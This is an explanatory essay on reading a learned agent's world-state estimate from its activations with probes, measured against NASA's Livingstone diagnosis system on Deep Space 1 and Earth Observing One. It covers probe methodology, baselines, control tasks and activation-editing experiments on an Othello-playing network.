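# Reading a Learned Agent's Estimate of the World from Its Activations

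## What does an exposed diagnosis show that a learned agent does not?

Autonomous machines have to keep track of surroundings they can only partly observe. A driving system must allow for a cyclist who has passed behind a van. A spacecraft must infer from a few indirect readings whether a valve has opened. The facts at a given moment, such as where the cyclist is or whether the valve is open, make up the *world state*. The machine's internal representation of those facts, which may be wrong, is its *state estimate*. The machine acts on this estimate, so an engineer needs to see it as well as the world to understand why the machine did something or predict what it will do next.

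Reading a system's estimate of the world was fairly easy in older, model-based systems. Programmers listed the machine's parts and the conditions each part could be in, and the software stored its current estimate of each part's condition under that part's name. An *exposed diagnosis* is a state estimate that a system stores explicitly, acts on and can show to its operators.

A *learned agent* is a neural network trained by reward or imitation to choose actions, and it has no such store. The network takes in an observation, such as a camera image, passes it through many layers of arithmetic and outputs an action, such as a steering angle. Its mapping from observations to actions is its *policy*, and the numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. If tracking the cyclist helps the network steer well, training may lead it to encode the cyclist's position somewhere in its activations.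 But nobody specifies where, and an engineer who prints out the activations sees thousands of unlabelled values. Researchers therefore train small separate models, called *probes*, to predict facts about the world from the activations.

How good such a readout must be depends on what it is meant to replace. Livingstone, a diagnosis program from NASA's Ames Research Center, is a useful standard because it flew on two spacecraft and its developers published its failures as well as its successes.

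### How Livingstone reaches a diagnosis

Before flight, engineers write a model that lists the components and the *modes* each one can be in, including both normal operation and known failures. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives seven modes for each modelled power switch: on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off and unknown. Each mode has constraints that must hold while the component is in it. For example, when a valve is closed, the flow through it is zero.

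*A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) treats each component as a transition system, a set of states with rules for moving between them. One rule covers normal behaviour, such as a valve opening on an "open" command, and others cover failures, which can happen at any step. The constraints are deliberately coarse. Monitoring software sorts raw sensor values into bins such as low, nominal and high, and Livingstone reasons over the bins. Engineers can write such a model without knowing the exact physics, and small errors in the model rarely cause false diagnoses.

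In flight, Livingstone receives a copy of each command that the control software sends to the hardware. From its previous estimate and the model it predicts the mode that each component should now be in, and from the modes it predicts the sensor readings. Then it compares the prediction with the readings that arrive. In symbols, if S is the set of states the spacecraft might be in, then after a command c and new readings r

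S(new) = F(S, c) ∩ R(r)

where F(S, c) contains every state that could follow under the model, by normal behaviour or by failure, and R(r) contains every state compatible with the readings.

Any component might fail at any step, so this set is far too large to write out. Livingstone starts by assuming that everything has worked and considers failures only when a reading contradicts that assumption. The contradiction narrows the search. If "the valve opened" and "the sensor works" together imply a reading that did not come, at least one of the two is false, and the contradiction does not implicate components that played no part in the prediction. Livingstone then tries combinations of failures, starting with the most likely, until it finds some that fit the readings. This procedure is called conflict-directed best-first search, and each combination that fits is a *candidate*.

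Livingstone uses the same model for repair. Given a goal such as "camera off", it searches the model for the commands that would reach the goal from the state it has just diagnosed while using the fewest resources.

### A worked example

Suppose the control software commands a valve to open, but the valve's position sensor still reads "closed". Engineers put the prior probability that the valve is stuck at 0.001 and that the position sensor has failed at 0.01. Assume for simplicity that the valve and sensor fail independently and that a failed sensor always reads "closed".

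Three candidates fit the reading: the sensor alone has failed (probability 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999), the valve alone is stuck (0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099), or both have failed (0.00001). Dividing each probability by their sum, 0.01099, gives 91% for the sensor alone and 9% for the valve alone. The sensible first conclusion is that the valve has opened and the sensor is wrong.

Now a flow meter downstream reads "no flow". The meter also fails with probability 0.01, and a failed meter always reads "no flow". An open valve would produce flow, so a failed position sensor no longer explains both readings. The flow meter would have to be broken too, and that pair of failures has probability 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0001. A stuck valve explains both readings by itself, with probability 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.00098.

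| Candidate | After the position reading | After the flow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Position sensor failed, nothing else | 91% | ruled out |
| Valve stuck, nothing else | 9% | 89% |
| Position sensor and flow meter both failed | not yet considered | 9% |
| Valve stuck and at least one sensor failed | 0.1% | 2% |

The order has reversed, although the valve is no more likely to stick than before. If the meter had shown flow, the stuck valve would have been ruled out.

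A belief state is a full list of possible world states with a probability for each. Livingstone keeps something cruder. Its second version, Livingstone 2, gives each failure a whole-number rank instead of a probability, with lower numbers for likelier failures, and adds the ranks when a candidate contains several failures. Adding ranks replaces multiplying probabilities, much as adding logarithms does. If each broken sensor has a rank of 2 and the stuck valve has a rank of 3, the stuck valve (3) is ranked likelier than two broken sensors (4), which agrees with the table. The operator sees the candidates in order of likelihood, but not the probability that the leading one is right.

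### Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control part of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft built to test new technology. Remote Agent had a planner, an executive that turned plans into commands, and a diagnosis system called Livingstone. The executive used Livingstone to track the state of the hardware and to find a repair when something failed, so Livingstone's diagnoses directly affected what the spacecraft did.

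The team could not count on a real fault occurring that week, so it fed Remote Agent false readings like those a fault would produce. It simulated four failures this way, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. On 17 May the camera appeared to be stuck on. The scenario called for repeated attempts to switch it off until Livingstone classed the switch as permanently stuck, and the planner then produced a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was drawing.

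The other three came on 21 May. An electronics unit stopped responding, and Remote Agent reset it. A sensor gave a wrong value, and Livingstone attributed the fault to the sensor rather than to the device it was measuring. Last, a thruster valve appeared to be stuck shut. Livingstone could infer from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two particular valves had stuck, but not which one. The design did not require a full diagnosis, because switching to a different set of thrusters fixed the problem in either case.

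Passing all four tests is a good result, but four is a small number, and the people who designed the tests had also written the model. The unplanned events of that week are more informative.

At about 7 a.m. on 18 May, some 20 hours into the run, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine as its plan required. Bernard and colleagues report that two threads of the executive had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. A timing error that had never appeared in thousands of runs on the ground caused the deadlock.

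Livingstone gave no warning, and it could hardly have done so. Its model of Deep Space 1 had 57 entries of 12 kinds, including switches, sensors, thrusters, valves and bus terminals, and all of them described hardware. Williams and Nayak had designed the formalism to describe software as well, but nobody had modelled the executive. There was also no discrepancy to find, because the last command was for the engine to thrust and the engine was thrusting. Livingstone's estimate was probably correct in every entry, even though the system as a whole had stopped working.

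Accounts differ on how the team found the bug. JPL quotes a team member who credits Remote Agent with supplying a list of possible reasons. The longer technical account by Bernard and colleagues describes engineers reading telemetry, the data a spacecraft sends to the ground. They could see that Remote Agent was still running and could rule out an aborted plan or a single lost command. The technical account is more believable, given what the model contained.

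A second surprise, on 21 May, did involve the state estimate. While the ion engine was starting up, a message confirming a change in the engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent. From then on, Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that Remote Agent therefore stopped commanding the start-up, which was the correct response to the information it had. The discrepancy did no harm, and the ground team quickly traced it to a message that was either not sent or not received, because the telemetry included the messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software.

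### Earth Observing One

The longer trial took place on Earth Observing One, an imaging satellite that NASA launched in 2000. In September 2004 engineers uploaded Livingstone 2, which can track several candidate explanations at once and return to one it had earlier ranked low. Its model covered two imaging instruments and the data recorder. Hayden, Sweet and colleagues describe 17 test scenarios in *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*. Two covered normal operation, and the other 15 each simulated one of the failures in the model.

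Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report success in 16 of the 17 scenarios in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*. The one failure was in a fault scenario, so Livingstone 2 diagnosed 14 of the 15 injected faults.

The missed fault concerned a gate that controls the flow of data from one of the instruments. The normal imaging sequence enables the gate and soon disables it again. Telemetry arrived too slowly to catch the interval between the two commands. By the time a reading came in, the gate was disabled, as expected, so the reading did not show that it had never been enabled. Livingstone 2 treats the system as working normally until a reading contradicts this, so it missed the fault. The engineers had seen the same miss in ground tests and expected it in orbit.

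In the initial checkout tests, Hayden and colleagues counted a run as successful if the injected fault was among the candidates and every other candidate also fitted the evidence, so a successful run did not have to narrow the diagnosis to one fault. Most of the fault scenarios began or ended with more than one candidate, typically a failure of the component or of its sensor. In one scenario, a power supply stayed on when it should have been off, and the later readings were not enough to tell whether the supply or the sensor was faulty.

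In another scenario, later readings identified the fault. A sensor indicated that an instrument's cover had not fully opened, so either the cover had jammed or the sensor was bad. When the sequence went on to close the cover, a different sensor showed it fully closed. A jammed cover could not have closed, so a bad sensor was the only remaining explanation.

After the scenarios, Livingstone 2 monitored normal operations for a total of at least 143 days. Nothing within its scope broke in that time, so it was never tested on a real hardware fault on this mission.

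Livingstone 2 raised two false alarms. One occurred when a download to the ground overlapped with an imaging run, and the system received the recorder's changed readings without the commands that had caused them. The other occurred when an overloaded processor delayed the notice of a command by less than a second, so the reading that showed the command's effect arrived first. This second alarm came at the end of a 55-day run, though the paper's conclusion describes that run as free of false positives.

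The sensors produced readings every one to four seconds, but the software that relayed them lagged, so Livingstone 2 had to wait between 8 and 40 seconds before it could safely treat a missing response as a fault. Unlike on Deep Space 1, nothing on the satellite acted on the diagnoses. Livingstone 2 only monitored, and its developers left the link to the onboard planner for later work. By the definition above, Earth Observing One carried only part of an exposed diagnosis.

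### What reached the ground

Deep Space 1 sent its operators the current diagnosis of each monitored device, along with notices of each step of the plan, at an average of about ten bits per second. That rate was too low to send the whole estimate, so Bernard and colleagues sent only the independent variables and ran a second copy of Livingstone on the ground to work out the rest.

A display called Stanley drew the result as a diagram of the spacecraft. Blue marked healthy components that were powered off, and green marked healthy components that were powered on. Yellow marked a recoverable failure, purple a degraded component and red a permanent failure. When a component failed, an alert appeared, and clicking on it opened the relevant part of the diagram. The operator could also view the history of every component's changes.

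The link was the weak point because each message recorded only what had changed since the last one, so a lost packet could leave a display wrong until something corrected it. During the flight, this problem caused the tool that tracked the plan's progress to produce false conclusions.

Operators could also change the estimate. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes a command that set a device's status to healthy or failed, whatever Livingstone had inferred. If operators mistakenly marked a device healthy, the software would try it, meet the same fault and diagnose it again, which would waste time but do little damage. The paper covers a fuller design than the one that flew, but the Deep Space 1 team reported meeting the objective of updating Livingstone's state from the ground.

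Earth Observing One's operators had a plainer display, a page of text listing the candidates with their ranks and the latest mode change. If several components changed mode in quick succession, the page could show only the last change.

Operators did not receive the reasoning behind a diagnosis. Livingstone 2 can trace that reasoning from a command through the expected reading to the conflict and the candidate diagnosis. Hayden and colleagues left this function out of the onboard software because it was part of the debugging code and would have needed extra bandwidth, a new type of telemetry packet and a way for operators to send up questions. An operator in 2004 could therefore read that the cover or its sensor had failed, and how the two explanations ranked, but had to reconstruct the reasoning alone. This was at least possible because the model was a document that people could read.

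### Where the models stopped

Engineers built the models for both missions by hand, from interviews with the people who knew the hardware. Bernard and colleagues call acquiring this knowledge a common bottleneck. The Earth Observing One team wanted to enlarge its model for the long run but lacked the resources to do it properly. The team had already left out attitude control, power and an instrument's cooling system, whose behaviour varies continuously and fits poorly into a few modes.

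Whoever builds a model by hand must also decide in advance which failures to include. The Deep Space 1 model had no failure mode for the main power buses because its builders judged such a failure too unlikely and too catastrophic to be worth diagnosing.

Livingstone's one provision for surprises is an "unknown" mode, which most components have. This mode has no constraints, so it fits any behaviour that the other modes do not. The program can therefore report that a valve has failed in a way nobody foresaw, but only because the valve is on its list of parts. Trouble in an unlisted part either does not show up in the diagnosis, as with the deadlock, or appears as a fault in a listed part, which is roughly what happened when the unseen download commands changed the recorder's readings.

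Livingstone 2 handled abrupt failures but could not forecast gradual wear, and it did not indicate how serious a fault was. It had to start with the satellite idle, or it would raise false alarms from the outset. On a processor that ran about eight million instructions per second, it also had to cut its search short, and in one scenario it listed only one of two equally likely double faults.

### A yardstick for readouts

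Despite these faults, Livingstone gave its operators a diagnosis they could inspect, which no learned agent provides on its own. Its record suggests what a readout meant for the same purpose should provide.

The readout should be *reliable*. It should usually be correct, and it should also raise few false alarms, because operators may run a system for months without incident. The figure to compare with is two false alarms in 143 days. When the evidence fits two explanations, a reliable readout should give both, because "the cover or its sensor" is more useful than a confident guess that is wrong half the time.

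An exposed diagnosis should be *complete over the modelled components*, so that every item on a known list has a status at every moment. Livingstone's list was short and left out the executive, but it was written down, so an engineer could check whether the absence of any report about the executive meant anything. A learned agent comes with no list, so whoever builds the readout has to draw one up, and the readout won't show the status of anything left off it.

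It should be *timely*, and how much delay is acceptable depends on the event. Forty seconds matters little for most faults in an instrument cover, but a car at motorway speed travels more than a kilometre in that time.

Finally, the readout should come from the same record the system acts on. A readout has *accuracy* if it agrees with the world, and *fidelity* if it agrees with the estimate the agent acts on, even where that estimate is wrong. On 21 May 1999, Livingstone's entry for the ion engine was inaccurate, but Remote Agent was using it, so it explained why the start-up had stopped. A readout of the engine's true state would have been more accurate but would not have given the operators that explanation.

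## How is a world state read out of activations?

To decode a learned agent's unlabelled activations, a researcher collects the activations and the true world state at many moments, then fits a probe that predicts the state from the activations. If the probe also predicts well at moments it wasn't fitted on, the activations contain information about the state in a form the probe can extract.

The board game Othello is a convenient example because its world state is small and unambiguous. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict a legal next move from lists of moves alone, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its activations could match the board only if it had computed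 the flips from the moves.

### From recording to test

The researcher starts by listing the state variables. For Othello these are the 64 squares, each labelled black, white or empty. A position in a street or a house can be a pair of coordinates, or the researcher can divide the area into cells and treat each cell as a label. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, laid an 8 × 8 grid over the surroundings of a simulated car, so another vehicle's position was one of 64 labels.

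Then the agent runs, and at every time step a program saves the activations together with the true state, which it can read directly from a simulator. The two records have to match in time. Pairing activations from move 20 with boards from move 19 would train the probe to decode the previous board. Jeon and colleagues shift the records on purpose, pairing the activations at one moment with a vehicle's position one to four seconds later, so that the probe forecasts the position instead of decoding the present one.

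A probe's score also depends on how the actions are chosen during the recording, because the probe has fewer situations to tell apart when the agent keeps to a few familiar ones. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) found that a probe's score on one counting task roughly halved when the recordings came from random actions instead of the agent's own.

The researcher must next choose which activations to read. The Othello network has eight layers, each of which produces 512 numbers per move, and Li and colleagues fitted separate probes to every layer. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one time step to the next as a memory, which is the natural place to look for anything the agent can no longer see. Trying many layers and reporting the best one inflates the result, since some layer may score well by luck. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a critical study of probe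 scores, therefore uses one set of games to pick the layer and another to score it.

Before fitting a probe, the researcher should set aside whole episodes, such as games or drives, for the test, rather than single moments. Consecutive Othello positions differ by only one new disc and a few flipped ones, so if move 20 of a game is in the training set and move 21 is in the test set, a probe can score well by memorising the game. Allchin trains on 70% of the episodes and tests on the other 30%. Li and colleagues shuffled individual positions before dividing them, so positions from one game could fall in both sets. This probably made little difference, since Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with 1,000 held-out games and report nearly the same accuracy for that kind of probe.

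Training and test episodes can be too alike even when they are separate, so a probe that does well on new drives through a familiar town may fail in another town. The same problem arises when probing language models for the coordinates of places, and *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tests for it by holding out one continent at a time.

The researcher now fits the probe while keeping the network's weights fixed. If those weights could change, the result would show what the network can learn about the board, not what it already computes.

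Let h be the list of activations at one moment. A linear classifier computes a score for each label k as a weighted sum of the activations,

score(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(score(k)) / Σ exp(score(j)), summed over all labels j

Training adjusts the weights w and offsets b to make the true labels in the training set as probable as possible. The readout is the label with the highest probability. With 512 activations and three labels, each Othello square needs 1,536 weights.

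For a position, a linear probe can output the coordinates directly,

ŷ = W h + b

and training minimises the sum of squared distances between the true and predicted positions, Σ |y − ŷ|². *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this least-squares method to read object positions from a language model. Barenholtz adds a penalty on large weights, a variant known as ridge regression, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise. The usual score is

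R² = 1 − Σ |y − ŷ|² / Σ |y − ȳ|²

where ȳ is the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always outputs the average position scores 0.

On the held-out episodes the researcher runs the finished probe at every step and compares its output with the truth.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe can only weigh and add. A nonlinear probe has a layer of its own between the activations and the answer:

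p = softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ h))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax converts scores into probabilities, as described above. Researchers use a nonlinear probe when a linear one fails and they suspect that the network encodes the information nonlinearly.

In Othello, the linear probes of Li and colleagues mislabelled at least 20% of squares at every layer, while their nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7%. They concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. But a probe with a hidden layer can do computation of its own, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe rather than the network had computed the board.

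Nanda and colleagues largely settled the matter by labelling discs "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white. This raised a linear probe's accuracy from 75% to 99.6%. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. No weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is gives the colour, but a small hidden layer can combine the two. The nonlinear probes had probably been doing this last step themselves. The network did the harder part, which was keeping track of the flips. A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher described the state in the wrong terms.

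Researchers still disagree about which kind of probe to use, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. Some prefer the simplest probe, so that any success is due to the network. Others prefer the most powerful probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information present. But no layer can hold more information about the world than the network's input did. In Othello, the moves determine the board completely, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from the moves alone. It is therefore more interesting to ask how much work it takes to extract the information than whether it is present.

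An operator who only wants to know where the discs are can use any accurate probe. If the goal is to learn what the agent is acting on, a powerful probe could mislead, because it might reconstruct the correct board even when the network no longer tracks it.

Running both a linear and a nonlinear probe takes little extra work and helps show how much the linear one misses. In one network layer that *Refit the Probe* (2026) examines, the linear probe reached 96.1% and the nonlinear one 96.9%, so the linear probe missed very little.

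### Baselines and control tasks

An accuracy figure means little without a simpler method's score for comparison. The simplest method always gives the most common label. In the Othello data of Li and colleagues, answering "empty" for every square is right about 53% of the time. Nanda and colleagues use a stricter version, which gives each square its most frequent label at that point in the game. It is right 61.8% of the time without using any information about the particular game.

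For rare events many researchers replace accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's alarms that are right) and recall (the share of events that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most discs do not flip on a given move, so a probe that never predicts a flip can have high accuracy, but its F1 score is zero because it detects no flips.

A probe on activations can also succeed because the information was already in the network's input, and a probe on the raw input checks for this. If a driving network receives the speed and heading of a nearby car, a weighted sum of those inputs can roughly predict where the car will be in one second. Jeon and colleagues therefore report the difference in F1 between a probe on the activations and a probe on the input. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning on 10,000 scenes, the activation probe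 scored 0.056 higher when predicting one second ahead. It scored 0.008 lower at four seconds, so at that range the network's processing had not made the other cars' positions easier to predict.

This baseline can account for much of a high score. Probes can predict the coordinates of places from a language model's activations with an R² of about 0.9. Barenholtz replaced the activations with fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur together in text, and obtained an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Because a probe with more inputs tends to score higher, Barenholtz also compared the activations and word vectors after reducing each to 300 numbers.

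An untrained network is a useful comparison because its random weights scramble the input without destroying it, and a probe can undo some of the scrambling. The best linear probe of Li and colleagues had an error of 26.7% on an untrained Othello network and 20.4% on the trained one, a difference of only about six points. For nonlinear probes, the error fell from about 25% to 1.7%, which is much better evidence that the probes were reading something training had produced. Nanda and colleagues report a much lower baseline, with 34% to 37% accuracy on an untrained network. Answering "empty" every time would beat that, so something was probably wrong with their baseline probe, and the figures from Li and colleagues are the safer comparison.

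The effect also appears in a language model. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes on an untrained model separated pairs of concepts with a median accuracy of 65% to 80%, depending on which activations they read, compared with 50% by chance. After the model was trained, the median was above 99%. Accuracy that high is little use for comparing layers or stages of training, because nearly all of them get the same score.

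A high score can also come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this while probing the language model ELMo for each word's part of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise the tag for each word. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

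A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have got most of its score on the real tags by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and raised its selectivity to 16.6 points. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who helped introduce linear probes in 2016, had compared them to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as material.

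An agent's recordings need another kind of random label because they contain patterns over time. An Othello board fills up steadily, so a probe that extracts only the move number will be right about many squares. To control for this, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the true labels among cases at the same position in a sequence. The shuffled labels preserve whatever can be predicted from position alone, and the real probe has to beat a probe trained on them. *Refit the Probe* instead swaps whole sequences of labels between cases. On its simplest task, the control probes stayed at 50%, while the real ones reached at least 99.97%.

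*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because random tags make an artificial task, which a pure memoriser solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained network, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe instead scored higher on random tags when it read untrained layers (about 76%) than when it read ELMo's second layer (65%).

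*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That seems too strong, since the linear probe on untrained layers still had a selectivity of 20.6 points. Low selectivity is a good reason for doubt, but the other baselines are still needed when selectivity is high.

### The recovery score

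Accuracies are hard to compare across variables when some labels are much commoner than others. Allchin converts them into a recovery score, the share of the possible improvement over the commonest-label guess that the probe achieves:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

Here "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the commonest label. Suppose that a door is closed 92% of the time and a probe reports its state correctly 96% of the time. Always answering "closed" leaves 8 points to find, and the probe finds 4 of them:

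(0.96 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.5

The same 96% accuracy would give a recovery of 0.92 if the door were open half the time and zero if it were closed 96% of the time.

Variables that rarely change distort both average accuracy and the recovery score. If 90 of 100 variables never change and a probe is right 60% of the time on the other ten, its average accuracy is still 96%. The recovery score isn't inflated in this way, but it becomes unstable. For a door that is closed 99.9% of the time, 2,000 test moments include about two when it is open, and getting one more of those right raises the recovery score by 50 percentage points.

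The usual remedy is to drop nearly constant variables before averaging. This is a serious problem for a readout meant to replace a diagnosis, because a valve that sticks once in a thousand runs would be dropped, even though it is the variable an operator most needs to see. It is better to stage the fault many times during recording, much as Livingstone's testers injected faults.

Garg gives a more general form of the score:

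recovery = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a simple predictor that the researcher wants to rule out, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. For Othello, Garg set the floor with a predictor that is given a record of who placed a disc on each square and when, but never computes flips. It labels about 80% of squares correctly. The table compares recovery above this floor with recovery above the chance level of 46% in the same data.

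| Probe on the Othello network | Accuracy | Recovery above chance | Recovery above disc placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.5% | 0.53 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 89.2% | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 98.6% | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The first probe seems to close half the gap between chance and perfect accuracy, but it is less accurate than simply recording who placed each disc. Only the "mine" and "yours" probe does well in both comparisons. Garg's nonlinear probe was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, which may be why it scores below the 98% in the original work. The baseline could also be higher, since a predictor that approximated the flips would score above 80%.

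The ceiling matters for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. If the camera images aren't enough to determine whether the cyclist behind the van has stopped, no probe can determine it either. Garg demonstrates the effect with a network that pools the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. On unfamiliar data, the readout's R² for a quantity that the network needs fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information, and the share recovered barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.82. An operator who saw only the drop in the readout's score would have wrongly blamed the network.

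### What a good score establishes

If a linear probe passes these tests, then a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information. Allchin says that an agent "recovers the state" only in this sense. To learn whether the agent acts on the information, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the behaviour. Training also doesn't ensure that the probe is faithful to the agent's own estimate. The probe is trained to match true world states, so it will use any information in the activations that helps, including information that has no influence on the agent's actions.

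A probe may also exploit something that only correlates with the variable. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) lists such spurious correlations among the weaknesses of probing. For example, Barenholtz found that language models' advantage over word vectors in predicting the coordinates of places lay mostly in getting the country right, and that none of the representations ordered places well within a country. A probe can therefore get a good R² for location even when the representation contains nothing like a detailed map.

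The same could happen in driving. If every pedestrian in the recordings is at a marked crossing, a probe for "pedestrian ahead" could score well by detecting the stripes. Held-out drives through the same streets would not reveal the mistake. It would appear when someone stepped into the road away from a crossing.

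## What has been read from game-playing networks?

The Othello network is the best known of the game networks that researchers have probed. It learned to continue lists of moves rather than to win, and it shows that a network can keep track of a board it is never shown. The evidence on whether networks trained to win also track the state of play comes from chess, Hex and a video game.

### Reading the Othello board

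Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games that a program generated by picking random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation does not explain this, because another copy, trained without the quarter of possible games that start with one particular opening move, still erred only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

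The input lists the squares in the order the players filled them. Since a disc never leaves the board, this list shows almost directly which squares are occupied. Nanda and colleagues could tell occupied squares from empty ones with 98.9% accuracy from activations partway through the first layer. The colours are harder to determine, because one move can flip discs placed thirty turns earlier.

Li and colleagues' probes labelled each square black, white or empty, and the table gives the percentage of squares they mislabelled at each layer.

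| Layer | Linear, untrained network | Linear, trained | Nonlinear, untrained network | Nonlinear, trained | Nonlinear, trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
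| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 | 12.4 |

In the trained network, the nonlinear probe's error falls steadily up to layer 7, so the network seems to work out the board state in stages. The error rises again at layer 8, whose output feeds directly into the move prediction. The linear "mine" and "yours" probes of Nanda and colleagues improve similarly, from 90.9% accuracy at the first of eight measuring points to 99.6% at the seventh.

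The last column comes from a second network, trained on championship games between people. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.2% of the time, and the board was harder to read from its activations. It had far fewer games to learn from, and the moves in those games were strategic instead of random, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

The errors also depend on how recently a square changed. Li and colleagues found that probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had changed a while ago, but not too long ago, and less accurate on squares that had just changed. An operator would care most about those newly changed squares, so a high average accuracy overstates how useful the readout is.

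*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) plotted the directions that the linear probes use for each square and found the rows and columns of the board, although the network was never given information about which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues had already found a jumbled version of this grid when they probed an untrained network, so training does not account for all of it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses this regularity in a probe that treats the square and the colour as separate concepts, whereas earlier work fitted unconnected probes to each square.

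### Editing the board

These results don't show that the network uses the board to choose its moves. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe decoded a different board, then checked whether the predicted moves fit the new board or the old one.

They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations x in small steps:

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

B′ is the board they wanted the probe to report, L measures how far the probe's output p(x) is from it, and α is the step size. Editing one layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc because the activations for earlier moves still carried the old information. They therefore edited one layer, let the network compute the next, and edited again. The best results came from starting at layer 4 and continuing through the last layer.

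They scored each edit by comparing the network's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting one error for each illegal move included and each legal move left out. If the altered board allows eight moves and the network's top eight contain seven of them and one illegal move, the score is two errors.

The edit reduced the average number of errors in the predictions, scored against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 cases, where no legal game can reach the altered boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is more impressive because the network cannot have memorised moves for positions that never occur.

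Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with plain addition. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. Flipping discs this way cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing discs cut them from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for "flipped on this move", and subtracting it cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. These results largely answer the worry that the probe, rather than the network, had computed the board, because changing the activations along directions the network did not use should not have produced the right new set of legal moves.

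Li and colleagues also used edits to measure how much each square contributed to a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the influential squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship network, the influence spread over much of the board, as expected if its moves depend on strategy. An operator could use a map of these contributions to see which part of a decoded state mattered for a decision, which a plain readout does not show.

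However, the network does not always need the full board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 squares first became readable with the layer at which the network first had every legal move right. From about move 30 onwards, the network often had the moves right at an earlier layer. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut that ignores much of the board may be enough. Edits still worked in late positions, cutting the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably has more than one way of finding legal moves. If so, the decoded board can be correct and influence the moves without being the only cause of a particular move.

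### Later tests of the Othello result

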